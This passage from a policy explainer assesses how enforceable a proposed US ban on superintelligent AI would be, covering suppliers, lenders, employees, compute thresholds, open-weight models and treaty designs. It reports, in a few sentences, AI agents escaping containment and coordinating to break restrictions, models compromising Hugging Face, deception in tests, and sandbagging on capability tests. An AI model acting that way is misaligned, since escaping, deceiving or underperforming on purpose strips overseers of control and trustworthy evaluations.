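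Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. Britain has a similar bill, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

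### What suppliers and staff could notice

If the bill becomes law and an American developer secretly plans a banned training run, anyone who knowingly helps could be punished as if they had committed the crime themselves, under a general federal statute on aiding federal crimes. A supplier that does not know about the plan faces much less legal risk, so it matters what each supplier can observe.

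| Who could refuse to help | What they could observe | What they could lose by helping |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Size of orders, delivery addresses, sometimes the chips' location | Its business, if it knew the purpose |
| Cloud provider | Number of chips, hours of use, network traffic | Its business, if it knew the purpose |
| Data-centre lender | The tenant, the power supply, the budget for chips | Much of the loan, if a court dissolved the tenant |
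| Insurer | Answers to questionnaires, results of any tests | The cost of claims it could not exclude |
| Investor | Budgets, strategy, sometimes board papers | Its whole stake |
| Auditor | Computing bills, and any records or models the company shares | Its reputation or professional licence |
| Employee | Code, test results, the purpose of the run | Up to 20 years of freedom |

#### Chips and cloud computing

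A chip maker would know little about the training run. The developer could order 100,000 B200 chips, worth about $3.1bn at the average price in the Supermicro case, and say it needed them to answer customers' questions. That might be true when it placed the order. If the chip maker refused to sell it more chips a year later, the developer could still use the ones it already had.

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data, because it knows how many chips the customer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. A customer with 10,000 H100s could reach the pause threshold in about 15 days. Running a popular chatbot might take as many chips, but chips used for training usually have to exchange data constantly, so the network traffic could help the provider tell the difference.

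*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, keep records and enforce the rules. These checks suit training better than everyday use, because a training customer is usually large, identifiable and committed to a long job. Under the US chip rules of November 2026, data centres must already investigate whether large customers are Chinese. A rule for domestic training runs could use some of the same records.

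Cloud providers may not want to look closely at how customers use their computing power. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also rent it computing power, so they would gain from its success twice. A law that required providers to report large training runs would be more reliable than one that punished them only for knowingly helping a developer break the ban, since a provider can avoid learning what a customer is doing.

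#### Lenders, investors and insurers

Lenders to data centres would worry about the buildings losing their tenants. Suppose a bank lends $5bn for a data centre and earns $50m a year after funding costs. If there is a 2% chance each year that a court dissolves the tenant, and the bank would then lose half the loan, its expected annual loss is $50m, which would cancel out its earnings. The bank could make the tenant promise not to train banned models, with a right to immediate repayment if the tenant breaks the promise. But banks usually know less about the models than about the building, so the bank might struggle to check whether the tenant was complying.

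Even the corporate death penalty, in which the government dissolves the company, might fail to deter a shareholder who expected the run to stay secret, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. For example, a fund might hold a $10bn stake in the developer that would be worth $12bn if the run succeeded. The fund would lose $10bn if the government discovered the run and dissolved the company, and gain $2bn otherwise. It would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of dissolution was below about 17%.

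Insurers would probably have little influence, since they often cannot cover deliberate crimes and the largest developers already bear much of their own risk. Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe insurance would give insurers more power, but they would still need a way to discover a secret training run.

#### Auditors and staff

Auditors see more than lenders do, but the company chooses what to show them. An accountant could notice a large computing bill without knowing what the company had trained. A technical auditor could test a finished model if the company disclosed it.

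Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet and were coordinating to break its restrictions. An auditor who visited every few months would be unlikely to find out sooner.

Employees are the most promising source of information, because someone has to write the code, run the training and test the model. If 100 people know about the run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. With ten people, it falls to about 18%. These figures are rough because colleagues influence one another, but they show why a developer would want to keep the group small. Keeping it small would be easier if AI could do more of the research.

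Some employees of AI companies already support a ban. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who objected to gambling on a technology that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Such employees might refuse to work on a banned training run or might report it, but a manager planning one would presumably keep them off the project.

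### Developers that don't need suppliers or customers

A developer could benefit from a superintelligence without selling it, by using it to design better chips, trade shares or do further AI research. If the developer never offered the system to hospitals, app stores or payment companies, they could not threaten to drop it. Such a system could also cause harm before its release. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke out of an isolated environment and compromised the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

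Some developers also own much of their computing power. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains models, so it has no outside cloud provider to alert the authorities. It still depends on TSMC to make the chips and on utilities for electricity, but neither can see what the chips are calculating. A smaller developer could buy enough hardware to exceed the pause threshold. At $25,000 per chip, a cluster of 760 H100s would cost about $19m and could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months.

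A government that wants a superintelligence can protect developers from almost all of these pressures by providing money, electricity and computing power, and by declining to prosecute. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI after training, including checks by cloud companies. Some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that was running the AI itself.

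### The trouble with testing the definition

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Developers can forecast them from smaller models, but a forecast that a system will beat people at "most domains or tasks" depends on which tasks they count. The sponsors' summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person, a specialist or the best specialist in each field. A developer could choose tests that its model does badly on, or train the model to score below human level when it recognises a test.

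The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause, but he opposes the permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post written before the sponsors released the full text, Marcus (2026) calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking. He warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". For example, an administration that disliked a developer might choose tests that made the developer's model look superhuman.

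Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. According to Roll Call, what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This strengthens the objection, because researchers have already shown in tests that chatbots can deceive people.

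Reports differ on how the bill treats these abilities. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch. A ban would be far more disruptive than monitoring, because cloud companies that feared prosecution might over-comply on a very large scale by refusing ordinary language models as well.

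The pause avoids most of these problems because it depends on the amount of computing, which a developer can calculate in advance and its cloud provider can check. But that amount is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

### Falling costs and downloadable models

A developer can stay below a computing limit and still build a highly capable system. Ansari describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: retraining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a model do more computation when it answers. With that extra computation, a system trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one that would otherwise need 10²⁶. The bill's threshold would apply only to the larger training run.

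The extra computation is becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, computing that costs $1m today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

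Those figures measure the cost of using models, so they don't directly show how fast training is getting cheaper. Even a slower fall in training costs would matter. If the cost of training a given model fell threefold a year (a hypothetical rate), a run that costs $1bn today would cost about $37m in three years. Many more organisations could afford it, and fewer would need a large lender or a special order of chips.

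Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, make control harder still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) compares them with the best closed models on cybersecurity. If the gap stayed the same, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model would be available to download about half a year later. A ban might widen the gap, because developers of open models would have less to copy from the leading laboratories, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

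Officials could respond by lowering the computing limit every year, but a lower limit would cover more universities and small companies. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a policy that decentralises the AI industry may make rules harder to enforce. The bill would be easiest to enforce while a few companies remain far ahead of everyone else.

Sanders has also proposed a restriction that is easier to check. In March 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors can see a construction site, and a lender would have little reason to finance a building that could not lawfully open. But existing data centres would keep running, and the moratorium would also delay buildings meant for harmless uses.

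### Permission instead of prohibition

Several rival proposals would let developers build advanced AI if they met certain conditions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

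AI companies have published plans too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's, which is modelled on aircraft regulation.

| Proposal | Main control |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill, after the pause | A charter for companies, plans before development, approval before public deployment |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
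| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's plan | Tests, with government power to block or reverse deployment |
| OpenAI's plan | An evaluator that cannot block deployment |

Suppliers could check a permit much more easily than a model's intelligence. A cloud provider could ask for the permit number before renting out 10,000 chips and refuse a customer who had none. Kraakman's "bouncers", gatekeepers who refuse to serve rule-breakers, need a simple test like this. The 2024 model bill in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* combined permits with hardware monitoring, a new federal office and changes to civil liability. Such a system would still depend on officials judging applications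 well, and unlicensed developers could still use their own chips.

The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so a company could apparently train a superintelligence and use it internally without approval. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this more directly, because an evaluator inside the company might see the model during development. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which would give insurers and investors a reason to ask about safeguards. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given level of performance would fall about 47-fold in that time.

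Marcus would prefer a permission requirement to a permanent ban, and quotes Anthony Aguirre's wording for one. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority that they can adequately control them. Marcus thinks this would give companies an incentive to solve the safety problems. The permanent ban has no exemption for companies that make their superintelligence safe. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate adequate control, and that officials under pressure might accept a weak demonstration.

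### How enforceable would the ban be?

Supporters have a good argument that the ban could work even if a determined company could evade it. The largest training projects need billions of dollars, thousands of chips and many skilled people. A company can gather these openly while superintelligence is legal, but after a ban it would have to hide its purpose from lenders, suppliers and most of its staff, and could not advertise the result to investors. This secrecy would probably slow the company down even if nobody reported it.

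Supporters of the ban can also point to the weakness of voluntary promises. Sanders's office cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it will accept. A statute would at least prevent a company from abandoning its promise because a competitor had moved ahead.

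The opponents' best objection to a purely American ban is that it could displace development to other countries. Marcus says that a permanent, unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Even if American developers obeyed the ban, a foreign government might continue the work, so the ban could fail to prevent superintelligence. The chip controls would slow some competitors, but smuggling and remote access have weakened those controls. According to Epoch AI's figures, China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so displacement might take years, though falling costs would shorten that delay.

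The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' concern but has not endorsed the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants a "more measured approach" and an enforceable, verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

### Designs for an international agreement

The bill would direct the US government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control and told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had understood the need to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev.

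*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards existed, which could take decades. The proposal starts from the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The paper adds that governments would need to respond even if the chance of extinction were only 10%.

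Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of its members' training runs and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The treaty would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold for a pause, and inspectors would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. The lower limits leave more room for error if training methods improve, but inspectors would have to watch far more sites.

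A treaty would address two weaknesses of the American bill. A developer could not escape the ban by moving to another member country, and the governments most able to protect a secret project would have agreed to inspections. However, a member could still hide chips, particularly if it had bought them before inspectors began counting. Research would also be harder to monitor than hardware, since a better training method can fit on a laptop.

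The main obstacle for now is political. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. But Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall. His administration would have to negotiate any agreement reached before January 2029.
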